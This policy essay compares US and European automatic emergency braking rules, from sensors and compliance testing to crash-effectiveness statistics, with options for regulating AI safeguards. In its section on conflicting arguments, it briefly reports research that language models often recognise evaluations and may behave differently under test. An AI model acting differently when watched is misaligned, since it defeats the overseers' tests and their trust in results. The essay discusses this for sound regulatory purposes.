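# Mandating specific safeguards in AI systems: lessons from automatic emergency braking rules

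## How automatic braking, safety standards and AI safeguards work

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) senses an imminent frontal crash and brakes, or adds braking force, without further action from the driver. Pedestrian AEB does the same when the vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces vehicle safety standards, required both on new light vehicles, which include passenger cars and most vans, SUVs and pickups. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Twenty carmakers had already voluntarily agreed in 2016 to fit simpler systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research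 body, announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that they had finished. A week earlier, NHTSA had said it wanted to move the federal deadline to 2031.

Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI. They can ask whether a complete AI system is safe enough to sell, or require every system of a certain kind to have particular safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. They can also do both. The braking rule is a precedent for deciding whether AI regulation should require particular safeguards and, if so, how to write the requirement.

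AEB can be compared with AI systems because it is also an automated system, though a narrow one. Its software uses uncertain sensor data to estimate whether a crash is coming and, if so, brakes the car, possibly against the driver's wishes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which makes AEB compulsory on new cars and vans, defines emergency braking separately from an "automated vehicle", which can move by itself for certain periods without continuous supervision. A car with AEB still needs its driver for everything except one kind of emergency, so the function is small enough to test on a track with a dummy car and a mannequin. Its errors are also easy to name, since the system can either miss a real danger or brake when there is none. Regulators call unneeded braking a false activation, and drivers call it phantom braking.

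### From sensor to brake

Most AEB systems use radar, a camera or both. A radar unit sends out a radio wave and times the reflection to measure an object's distance, then compares the returning signal with the original to measure its speed. In its 2023 proposal for the rule, NHTSA put the range of automotive radar at about 1 metre to more than 200 metres, and noted that darkness, rain and fog have relatively little effect on it. But radar is poor at telling one object from another, and the human body reflects radio waves weakly. With a camera behind the windscreen, software can identify a pedestrian or a road sign, but a single camera is bad at judging distance and can fail in darkness, heavy rain or low sun. Manufacturers therefore often combine data from both, which engineers call sensor fusion, partly to reduce unnecessary braking.

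The software then has to work out how soon the car would hit the object. A common measure is time to collision. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international set of technical requirements for AEB, defines it as the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary car 40 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2.9 seconds. The software has to keep recalculating this figure because either car may change speed.

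The harder a car can brake, the lower the time to collision can fall before the brakes must come on. A car moving at speed *v* and braking steadily at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives *v*/2*a*, the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. UN Regulation No. 152 requires the system to call for braking of at least 5 metres per second squared. At exactly that rate, the car doing 50 km/h has to start braking about 19 metres from the stationary car, at a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. If it could brake twice as hard, it could wait until 0.7 seconds. (Both calculations leave out the time brake pressure takes to build.) Waiting longer is useful because the driver may still steer away and the sensors can gather more evidence that the danger is real.

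Before it brakes, the system warns the driver with a sound and a light on or near the instrument panel, and in some cars with a vibration in the seat or steering wheel. Carmakers sold this feature, called forward collision warning, separately before they connected it to the brakes. FMVSS 127 requires both a sound and a visual signal. Under UN Regulation No. 152, if the car is closing too fast to avoid the crash and the system can anticipate the crash early enough, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts.

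If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes. It can do this because modern cars already have antilock brakes and electronic stability control, which let a computer adjust the brake pressure at each wheel without the driver pressing the pedal. If the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash, the system adds force. NHTSA's older tests treated these as two functions, "crash imminent braking" and "dynamic brake support", but the agency now counts both as parts of AEB.

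Drivers can usually override AEB. Under UN Regulation No. 152, a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator, must be able to interrupt the braking. The regulation also lets carmakers fit an off switch, as long as turning AEB off takes at least two deliberate actions and it comes back on the next time the car starts. FMVSS 127 is stricter and forbids any control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, with an exception for law enforcement.

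AEB does not cover every frontal crash. The sensors have a narrow field of view, so current systems work mainly when the car is travelling straight and may not detect a pedestrian who steps out as the car turns at a junction. Snow or dirt on a sensor can disable AEB, so the US standard also requires the car to alert the driver when the system is not working properly.

### Who checks that a vehicle complies

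The United States and Europe both require AEB, but they check it in different ways. In the United States, NHTSA issues safety standards under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, which means roughly that two laboratories running the same test on the same car should get the same result. NHTSA does not approve cars. Its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), written for newcomers to the industry, describes a system of self-certification, in which manufacturers must take "reasonable care" when certifying that their vehicles meet every applicable standard.

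NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. Each year its compliance office picks a sample of models and, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, buys them from ordinary dealerships so that the test car is one a customer could have bought. Independent laboratories under contract run the tests. The office publishes its laboratory procedures, and manufacturers can follow them, but it advises them to test more stringently because a car that passes the published procedure does not necessarily meet the whole standard. Manufacturers must meet the standard, and the agency uses the tests to check whether they have. In a notice about unusual vehicle designs, NHTSA (2020) restated its position that a manufacturer may certify a car even if its design prevents the agency from running the tests on it.

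When a car appears to fail, the manufacturer can examine the vehicle, the instruments and the results. NHTSA then decides whether to open a full investigation. Most of the pressure at this stage is on the manufacturer to recall the car voluntarily, which means notifying owners and fixing the fault, usually at no charge. If it refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing, formally find that the car does not comply and order the recall. NHTSA can also act on safety-related defects that no standard covers, so a car that passes every AEB test may still be recalled for phantom braking.

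In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines this process, called type approval, as a procedure in which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. For AEB under the UN regulation, the manufacturer submits a car that represents the type, along with documents that describe the basic design of the braking system. A "technical service", a testing body that the authority has designated, runs the tests. If the car passes, the authority issues the approval.

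The contrast with the United States is real but easy to exaggerate. A European authority approves each vehicle type but does not inspect every car, and the manufacturer itself issues a certificate of conformity stating that each one matches the approved type. Europe also tests cars that are already on the market. According to a European Parliament summary of the 2018 law, each country must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there, and never fewer than five, so a country with two million new registrations must run at least 50. Type approval differs in that a public body examines the product and can reject it before anyone drives it.

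### What a rule can ask for

Self-certification and type approval determine who checks a product and when. Under either system, regulators have several options for what a rule requires of the product.

A performance standard sets a result to be achieved in a defined test and leaves the means to the maker. The core of FMVSS 127 is a performance standard that requires a car travelling at set speeds to stop or slow in time to avoid touching a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. Carmakers can choose which sensors to use. NHTSA had seen peak braking from 0.31 to 1.27 *g* (1 *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared) in tests of 2017 to 2019 models, and it chose to specify the crashes that the car must avoid instead of how hard it must brake.

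A design standard prescribes the part or method to be used. FMVSS 127 includes some design requirements in its rules for the warning light. The light must sit within a set angle of the driver's line of sight, and NHTSA widened the vertical limit from 10 to 18 degrees after carmakers and others commented, so that the light could go in the upper half of an ordinary instrument panel. A carmaker must keep within the angle even if it finds a better place for the light. The UN regulation's minimum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared also resembles a design standard, since it fixes how hard the car must brake as well as what the braking must achieve.

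A process requirement obliges the developer to assess and manage risks in a documented way, but sets no required result. UN Regulation No. 152 comes close to this for false activations. The manufacturer must design the system to keep warnings to a minimum and to avoid braking where a driver would see no danger, and must demonstrate this in an assessment of the safety of the car's electronic controls. The assessment covers listed traffic situations, but the general duty has no numerical limit, such as a maximum number of false activations per thousand kilometres. Much therefore depends on the assessor's judgement.

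A feature mandate requires every product to have a particular safeguard, and it can exist separately from a performance standard. UN Regulation No. 152 is what its drafters call an "if-fitted" regulation. It governs how AEB must perform in cars that have it, but lets each country decide whether to require it. The EU made AEB mandatory in Regulation 2019/2144. In the United States, the infrastructure law of November 2021 called for both minimum performance standards and AEB on every new passenger vehicle, according to a later NHTSA notice. Without a performance standard, a maker could comply with a mandate by installing a system that barely works.

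Whole-system approval is a decision that a complete automated system is safe enough to be sold or used. A licence for a driverless taxi is one example. Europe's "whole-vehicle type-approval" is partly this kind of approval, but a maker can get it step by step, by collecting all the separate certificates for the braking system, the lights and so on. An authority that approves a car this way has mostly checked it against a list of particular requirements, one of which is AEB. Whole-system approval can therefore include requirements for specific safeguards, at least for a product as well understood as a car.

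### AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a distinct measure in or around an AI system meant to prevent a defined harm. Four examples cover most kinds of safeguard, and they resemble AEB to different degrees.

The AI safeguard most similar to AEB is the misuse filter, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that developers typically run alongside the main AI model. It scores each request, or each answer as the model produces it, for the likelihood that it would help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, and blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Much like AEB, it detects, estimates and then acts, and it involves a similar trade-off. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones, such as a question from a vaccine researcher. These false blocks are the counterpart of AEB's false activations. One large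 difference is that a person who wants weapon instructions will reword the request until something gets through, whereas pedestrians don't try to evade the camera.

A chatbot's crisis protocol is a set procedure for conversations in which a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The system detects the signs, interrupts the conversation and gives the user a helpline number. Some versions also bring in a human reviewer. Detecting these signs is harder than detecting an obstacle on the road, because a novelist writing a sad scene may use the same words as someone in danger. The harm from a missed case is also harder to see, because the chatbot's operator may never learn what happened to the user.

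A label on AI-made content discloses that a machine produced an image, recording or text. It may be a visible notice, a hidden signal in the file (a watermark) or a record attached to the file. The developer can label everything its system produces, so it doesn't need to detect a danger or set a threshold. Like AEB's warning without the braking, the label informs people, who may or may not act on it. It can fail if someone crops out the notice or strips the record from the file.

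The last example is human confirmation before an AI agent acts. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as sending messages, making payments or deleting files. This safeguard requires the agent to get a person's approval before certain actions. It reverses the roles in automatic braking, where the machine steps in when the driver fails to act. Needless prompts are the equivalent of phantom braking. A person who has approved many harmless requests in a row is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

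## Deciding whether to regulate a feature, a whole system or the developer's process

Anyone drafting an AI safety rule first has to choose what the rule will apply to. Suppose a government wants to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. A feature mandate would require every chatbot to run a misuse filter that blocks a set share of dangerous requests. Under whole-system approval, an agency would examine each model, and companies could release only the ones it judged safe enough. A process requirement would make each developer assess the risk, write a plan for managing it and open its records to inspectors.

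The regulator needs different things for each option. A feature mandate works only if the government knows which safeguard prevents the harm. Approving a whole system requires a measure of safety and a minimum score. A process requirement takes less knowledge at the start, because the developer does the analysis, but inspectors must be able to judge the analysis by its quality rather than its length.

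Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and David Lazer, a political scientist, offered a rule of thumb for this choice in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can prescribe a technology when the firms it regulates are much alike, and it can set a performance standard when it can measure results at reasonable cost. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommended requiring firms to make their own plans for managing risks. Cars suit technology and performance rules well, since they have similar brakes and anyone can see whether a test car hit the dummy. AI systems as a whole suit neither, because a hiring tool and a coding agent have little in common, but a rule can cover something much narrower.

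### US standards cover the car but not the driving

The United States requires AEB and many other features in new cars, but it has no standard for how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. A company that wants to sell a driverless car certifies that the car meets every existing standard, but none of them tests whether it can change lanes safely. NHTSA can act afterwards if the car seems defective. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. Each crash involved changing lanes, responding to another vehicle in or entering the lane, or responding to an object that partly blocked it.

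NHTSA has known about this gap since at least 2020, when it asked the public in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* how it should define and assess the safety of an automated driving system. In March 2026 it announced that it had begun work on performance requirements. The government's July 2026 regulatory agenda lists the project as RIN 2127-AM99. According to the entry, which the law firm Sidley quotes in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning driving skills, and to assess them with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. The agency has not yet proposed a rule, and Sidley doubts that it will finish one under the current administration.

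Part of the difficulty is legal. NHTSA acknowledged in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that a standard for automated driving systems would also have to be stated in objective terms, with a test that lets a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. A braking test can meet both requirements with a dummy car and a set speed. But city driving presents far more situations than any fixed list of tests can cover, and a manufacturer could train its system on the list.

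### A required feature that technology overtook

The US standard for light-vehicle brakes, FMVSS 135, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop both requirements for vehicles that have no manual driving controls. The pedal has no use in such a vehicle and might be dangerous. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a passenger could interfere with the driving system by pressing it, accidentally or on purpose.

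NHTSA would keep the required stopping distances and only has to change when the measurement starts, from the moment a foot presses the pedal to the moment the driving system sends its electronic command. The proposal would also drop a requirement, taken from an older standard, that the parking brake work by friction, but would still require the brake to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope. The requirements that specify a result need little more than a new definition, while those that specify a part have gone out of date.

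NHTSA has drawn a general lesson from cases like this. In a notice about "vestigial" rules in the Federal Register (2026), it argued that detailed hardware requirements "often ossify" and lead manufacturers to design for the test procedure instead of the safety goal behind it. The agency has political reasons to stress the burden of old rules, since a presidential order directs agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for each new one. But old rules do create work for regulators. Sidley counts eight separate rulemakings to adapt ten vehicle standards to cars without drivers.

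Companies have had to ask for exemptions in the meantime. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards and received it in the summer of 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption, and Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating.

The pedal requirement is weaker evidence against feature mandates than it may look, because it made sense while every car had a driver and the government can repeal it now that some do not. It is more useful as a warning about how to word requirements. FMVSS 127 has a similar problem, because it requires a warning light near the driver's line of sight, which makes no sense in a car without a driver. Its main requirement, that the car stop before it hits something, applies equally well with or without a driver.

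### How governments approve a whole driving system

In August 2022 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which lets authorities approve the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle, such as a driverless shuttle that serves a defined area. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks how the vehicle handles a range of traffic scenarios and requires reports once the vehicle is in service. The manufacturer must set its own limit for the remaining risk, and the regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide.

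Nobody can confirm a figure like that by driving the vehicle before approval. If deaths happen at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a manufacturer needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires

*T* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

For one death per ten million hours, *T* is 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND did a similar calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. If the manufacturer changes the software before the fleet has driven that far, the earlier miles are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

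Regulators therefore rely heavily on the manufacturer's reasoning. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The manufacturer starts with a claim, such as "this shuttle is at least as safe as a careful driver on these streets". It divides that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the shuttle detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and gives evidence for each. The regulator looks for claims that the evidence does not support and hazards that the argument leaves out. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people.

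Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for hazards too early, so a safety case needs a reader who is skilled and independent enough to challenge it.

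The United Nations has now made this approach the international model for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-standards forum adopted two sets of rules, one for countries that use type approval and one that also suits countries that rely on self-certification. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The drafts had few fixed pass marks. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Whole-system approval of this kind therefore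 consists largely of process requirements, followed by an official decision.

At the time of the vote, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The United States voted in favour, but Covington notes that the rules have no legal force there unless NHTSA conducts its own rulemaking. A rule built on safety cases will be hard to fit into a statute that demands objective tests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the vote but called the rules a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

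Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must also have a company responsible for how it drives, so the police and the regulator know whom to pursue after a crash.

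In the United States, NHTSA proposed a voluntary version in January 2025, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP. Companies that joined would have accepted reporting duties and independent assessment in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because few companies seemed likely to join. Crowell & Moring quote the carmakers' trade association, which thought the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most applicants, and the National Safety Council, which wanted the programme to be mandatory. Both objections make sense, because a company gains little from an approval it does not need to sell its product.

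A company whose vehicle lacks a required part can ask NHTSA for an exemption to sell it, usually by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Until recently, the agency fixed any conditions for the vehicle's whole life. NHTSA now issues an "operational authorization" that it can change as the system develops, because a service that starts at low speed in one district may later expand well beyond that. AI developers also update their models often, so an approval for a model would need conditions that the regulator can change.

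A driverless car without a steering wheel and pedals needs an exemption, so NHTSA reviews it before it goes on sale. If the car keeps them, it needs no exemption, and NHTSA does not review its driving system before sale. NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has updated its standards. If so, updating the old requirements for pedals and mirrors will remove the main reason the federal government has had to review a driverless car as a whole before it goes on sale.

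### The same choice for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to product approval. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. But for most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own system. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

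The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, through requirements on the developer's process. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Unlike cars, these models do not need approval before they go on the EU market.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for the most capable models as one way to enforce safety standards, but worried that licensing could protect large companies from competition.

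Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. These are process requirements that the companies set for themselves, without a regulator. The frameworks have made the companies' reasoning easier to examine, but each company can change its own thresholds.

Safety cases could connect such frameworks to an official decision. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Arguments about control measures depend on particular safeguards. A developer who argues that a misuse filter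 makes its model safe needs to know how often the filter fails, and a performance standard for filters would supply that figure.

Coglianese has also applied his earlier work to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They recommend management-based regulation, which they call a "leash". Developers would have room to explore but would have to keep identifying and managing their risks under human oversight.

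Jonas Schuett and colleagues reach a partly similar conclusion about the most capable models in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce and leave more room for dispute. They recommend that governments start with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them and build up expert staff quickly, then move towards specific rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. Their advice is therefore weaker where a safeguard is already well understood.

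The argument for feature mandates has come partly from industry. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed that the law require operators to build "safety brakes" into AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, and to test them regularly. It compared them with the brakes in lifts and trains. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that run such systems, so it saw the feature as one layer among several. Legislators in some places have already required specific safeguards, including crisis protocols for chatbots.

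| Option | Example in vehicles | Example in AI | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mandate | AEB; the brake pedal | Microsoft's proposed "safety brakes" | It misses hazards that nobody listed, or goes out of date |
| Whole-system approval | EU and UK approval of driverless vehicles | Licences for the most capable models | There is no agreed test, or the approval falls behind the product |
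| Process requirement | Safety management under the UN rules | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | It turns into paperwork |

### Where the arguments conflict

A feature mandate is attractive mainly because people can check compliance. A test laboratory can see whether a car braked, and a court can decide whether a chatbot gave a helpline number. Whole-system approval and process requirements depend on expert judgement, which a company can dispute for years. When NHTSA wrote FMVSS 127, it refused to accept process documents in place of braking tests.

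A feature can also pass its test but fail in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash used the case in *The Law of the Test* (2017) to show how a performance standard can lead companies to optimise for the test. AI makes this problem worse because a model may adjust its behaviour without any engineer intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell a test from real use. Approval of a whole model depends on even more tests, so the problem is a reason to check safeguards after release whichever option a government picks.

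Another objection to regulating features is that they leave gaps. Avride's cars could have had excellent emergency brakes and still changed lanes badly. NHTSA acknowledges this gap in its brake-pedal proposal, which, Covington reports, separates whether a car brakes at the right moments from whether its brakes work. Similarly, a biological weapons filter doesn't stop a chatbot from encouraging an eating disorder. The usual reply is that a mandate sets a minimum and other law covers the rest. That works for cars, because NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect that no standard mentions. Where no regulator has a similar power over AI, a list of required features provides much less protection.

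Harm can also come from parts that each work as intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has argued that many accidents in complex systems happen this way. The braking rule provides a mild example. The 2026 agenda includes a possible exemption from bumper standards for cars with AEB sensors, presumably because the sensors and the bumper need the same space. With AI, a misuse filter could block a message about overdoses before it reaches the crisis protocol, and a person in danger would get a refusal instead of a helpline. Two separate mandates could cause that failure even if both safeguards passed their own tests. Someone has to be responsible for how the parts work together, and the developer is the obvious candidate. This is the best argument for adding a process requirement to a feature mandate, though it gives no reason to drop the mandate.

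Whole-system approval is harder for general-purpose models than for driving systems. Regulators can compare a driving system with a competent human driver, but no single human standard covers a model that writes code, answers medical questions and carries out tasks online. Its developer may not know what customers will build with it. An agency could still review a safety case, as vehicle authorities will under the UN rules, but it would lack the agreement those authorities have on what the system should do. Approval is more realistic for an AI product with one defined use, such as reading X-rays, because a regulator can compare its errors with those of doctors.

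Process requirements don't need a test, and they can cover hazards that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Some evidence suggests they work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) found that factories cut toxic releases more than others did when American state laws made them plan how to reduce pollution. But factories could count their releases, while a developer planning against a rare catastrophe has no such count, so neither it nor the inspector can easily learn whether the plan was any good.

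"Leashes, not guardrails" is therefore sound advice for AI as a whole, but not for every AI hazard. Coglianese and Crum are right that no fixed list of features could make a general-purpose model safe. But cars are also varied and complicated, and regulators made progress by choosing one kind of crash and requiring one kind of protection. They did not wait for a test of driving as a whole, which the United States still lacks.

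### When a feature mandate fits

A feature mandate makes sense when four conditions hold, and AEB meets them better than any current AI safeguard does.

The hazard must be known, meaning that people can describe the harmful event before it happens and recognise it afterwards. A car hitting the one in front is easy to describe, and police reports record such crashes. A chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts can also be described. But "loss of control of an advanced AI system" could cover many different events, so a government worried about it would not know which feature to require.

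The safeguard must also be mature, meaning that several companies already use it in ordinary products and know how it fails. AEB was already in ordinary cars when NHTSA wrote its standard, so the agency could study how it performed. If only one company has a working safeguard, a mandate may give it a monopoly or force its rivals to install a poor copy. A government can require a safeguard that nobody has built, but it then depends on research that may fail.

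A laboratory must also be able to measure the required result. It can check that a car does not touch the mannequin, or use a dummy bank account to check that an agent asks for confirmation before it sends a payment. It could not test whether a model treats users fairly in the same way, because testers would disagree about what counts as a pass. Where the result is vague, officials tend to prescribe a specific component instead, and the requirement then becomes outdated, as the brake pedal requirement did.

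Finally, the test conditions must be stable enough that a pass is still valid a year later. Roads and human bodies change slowly, so a braking test stays relevant for a long time. Attackers, by contrast, can reword their requests, which can make a fixed test of a misuse filter useless within months. A regulator that mandated filters would need to keep updating the test. It would also have to specify who must run the filter, since a filter on a company's servers offers no protection when people can download the model and run it without the filter.

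If a serious hazard does not meet all four conditions, a government can still require developers to manage it and report how their safeguards perform. This builds the evidence that a later mandate would need. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar path from principles to rules for the most capable models, but a regulator could take it one hazard at a time. For example, it could require labels on AI-made content while keeping defences against biological misuse under supervision.

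## Showing that the safeguard works in use

After promising in 2016 to make AEB standard, carmakers put it into millions of cars before any federal rule required it. This let researchers compare cars with and without it on the same roads. A track test can show that a new car stops for a dummy under set conditions, but real crashes also involve rain, drunk drivers and owners who have switched the system off.

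The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and NHTSA set up in 2018 to pool their data. MITRE, an independent non-profit research organisation, runs the partnership and analyses the data. For *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine carmakers with more than 80% of the US market supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers against police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023 and found 7.7 million of the vehicles, including 2.1 million in the kinds of crash that the systems studied are meant to prevent.

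Carmakers help direct this research and have an interest in good results, but other researchers have reached almost the same figure for front-to-rear crashes. In the preamble to its 2024 rule, NHTSA cites the insurer-funded IIHS's 2020 estimate of a 50% reduction.

### Comparing cars without knowing how far they drove

Cars with AEB are newer on average and their owners may drive them more, so a simple count of crashes would be misleading. Police reports do not record how far a car has travelled, so researchers use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses one kind of crash to estimate how much time each group of cars spent in traffic.

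The method starts with crashes in which one car runs into the back of another. AEB can stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it should make little difference to whether somebody else hits that car from behind. Cars that spend more time in traffic will get hit from behind more often, whatever equipment they have. For each group, researchers therefore divide the number of striking cars by the number of struck cars, and then compare the two ratios:

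effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

The counts in this example are invented:

| Group (invented counts) | Striking cars | Struck cars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 1,500 | 2,500 | 0.6 |
| Without AEB | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

AEB reduced crashes by an estimated 40%, after adjusting for time spent in traffic. Cars with AEB ran into other cars 1,500 times, compared with 2,000 times for cars without it, a difference of 25%. But the cars with AEB were also hit from behind more often (2,500 times, compared with 2,000), which suggests that they spent more time in traffic. Cars without AEB ran into other cars as often as they were hit from behind. At that rate, the cars with AEB would have run into other cars 2,500 times, so 1,500 is a 40% reduction.

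PARTS counted only crashes between two vehicles and left out any vehicle that was reversing or parked. It then used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate the odds that a car in one of these crashes was the one that struck the other. The estimated effect of AEB is the difference that remains between cars with and without it after the model adjusts for many other factors, including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, type of vehicle and model year.

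The method assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car gets hit from behind. That may not be quite true, since a car that brakes for no reason can surprise the driver behind it. Suppose phantom braking caused 100 of the 2,500 struck-car crashes in the invented example. Only 2,400 would then reflect time in traffic, the ratio would be 0.625 and the true reduction would be 37.5%, or about 33% if the 100 extra crashes also counted against AEB. The bias is small unless such crashes are common, but a regulator should know about it because it makes some of the harm from false activations look like a benefit. PARTS defends its choice of comparison by citing a separate study that used the mileage of individual vehicles.

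Driving habits could also distort the result. Someone who pays extra for a safety package may keep a longer distance from the car ahead. That driver would hit fewer cars even without AEB, but would still get hit from behind about as often as other drivers. The regression controls for age and sex but not for how cautiously people drive.

### How much AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes

Cars with AEB ran into the car ahead about half as often as cars without it. PARTS also estimated the effect separately for more serious crashes, judging seriousness by the worst injury that police recorded for anyone involved.

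| Front-to-rear crashes | Crashes by cars with AEB | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115,223 | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 8,375 | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 1,064 | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data after allowing for chance. The first row covers more than 100,000 crashes, so chance hardly matters there, but a large sample does not remove a bias such as the one from cautious drivers. The label in the second row is a little misleading, because in nearly 90% of those crashes the worst injury was what police call a "suspected minor injury". The reduction for these minor-injury crashes alone was 57.0%.

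PARTS compared the crashes in every row with the same set of struck cars, whatever the injuries in those crashes. Comparing serious crashes only with other serious crashes would have been a mistake, because AEB may turn a serious crash into a minor one by slowing a car from 60 to 30 km/h before it hits. That crash then disappears from the serious group, as it should, because AEB reduced the harm. With this approach, however, nobody can tell from the figures how many injury crashes AEB prevented and how many it only made milder.

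The smaller effect on fatal and serious crashes is probably real, since its interval lies entirely below the other two. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB systems were not built to handle. It also tried to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone but had too few cases for a stable result, so its best evidence on saving lives is still a figure that combines deaths with serious injuries. The partnership plans to repeat the analysis with the federal database of fatal crashes.

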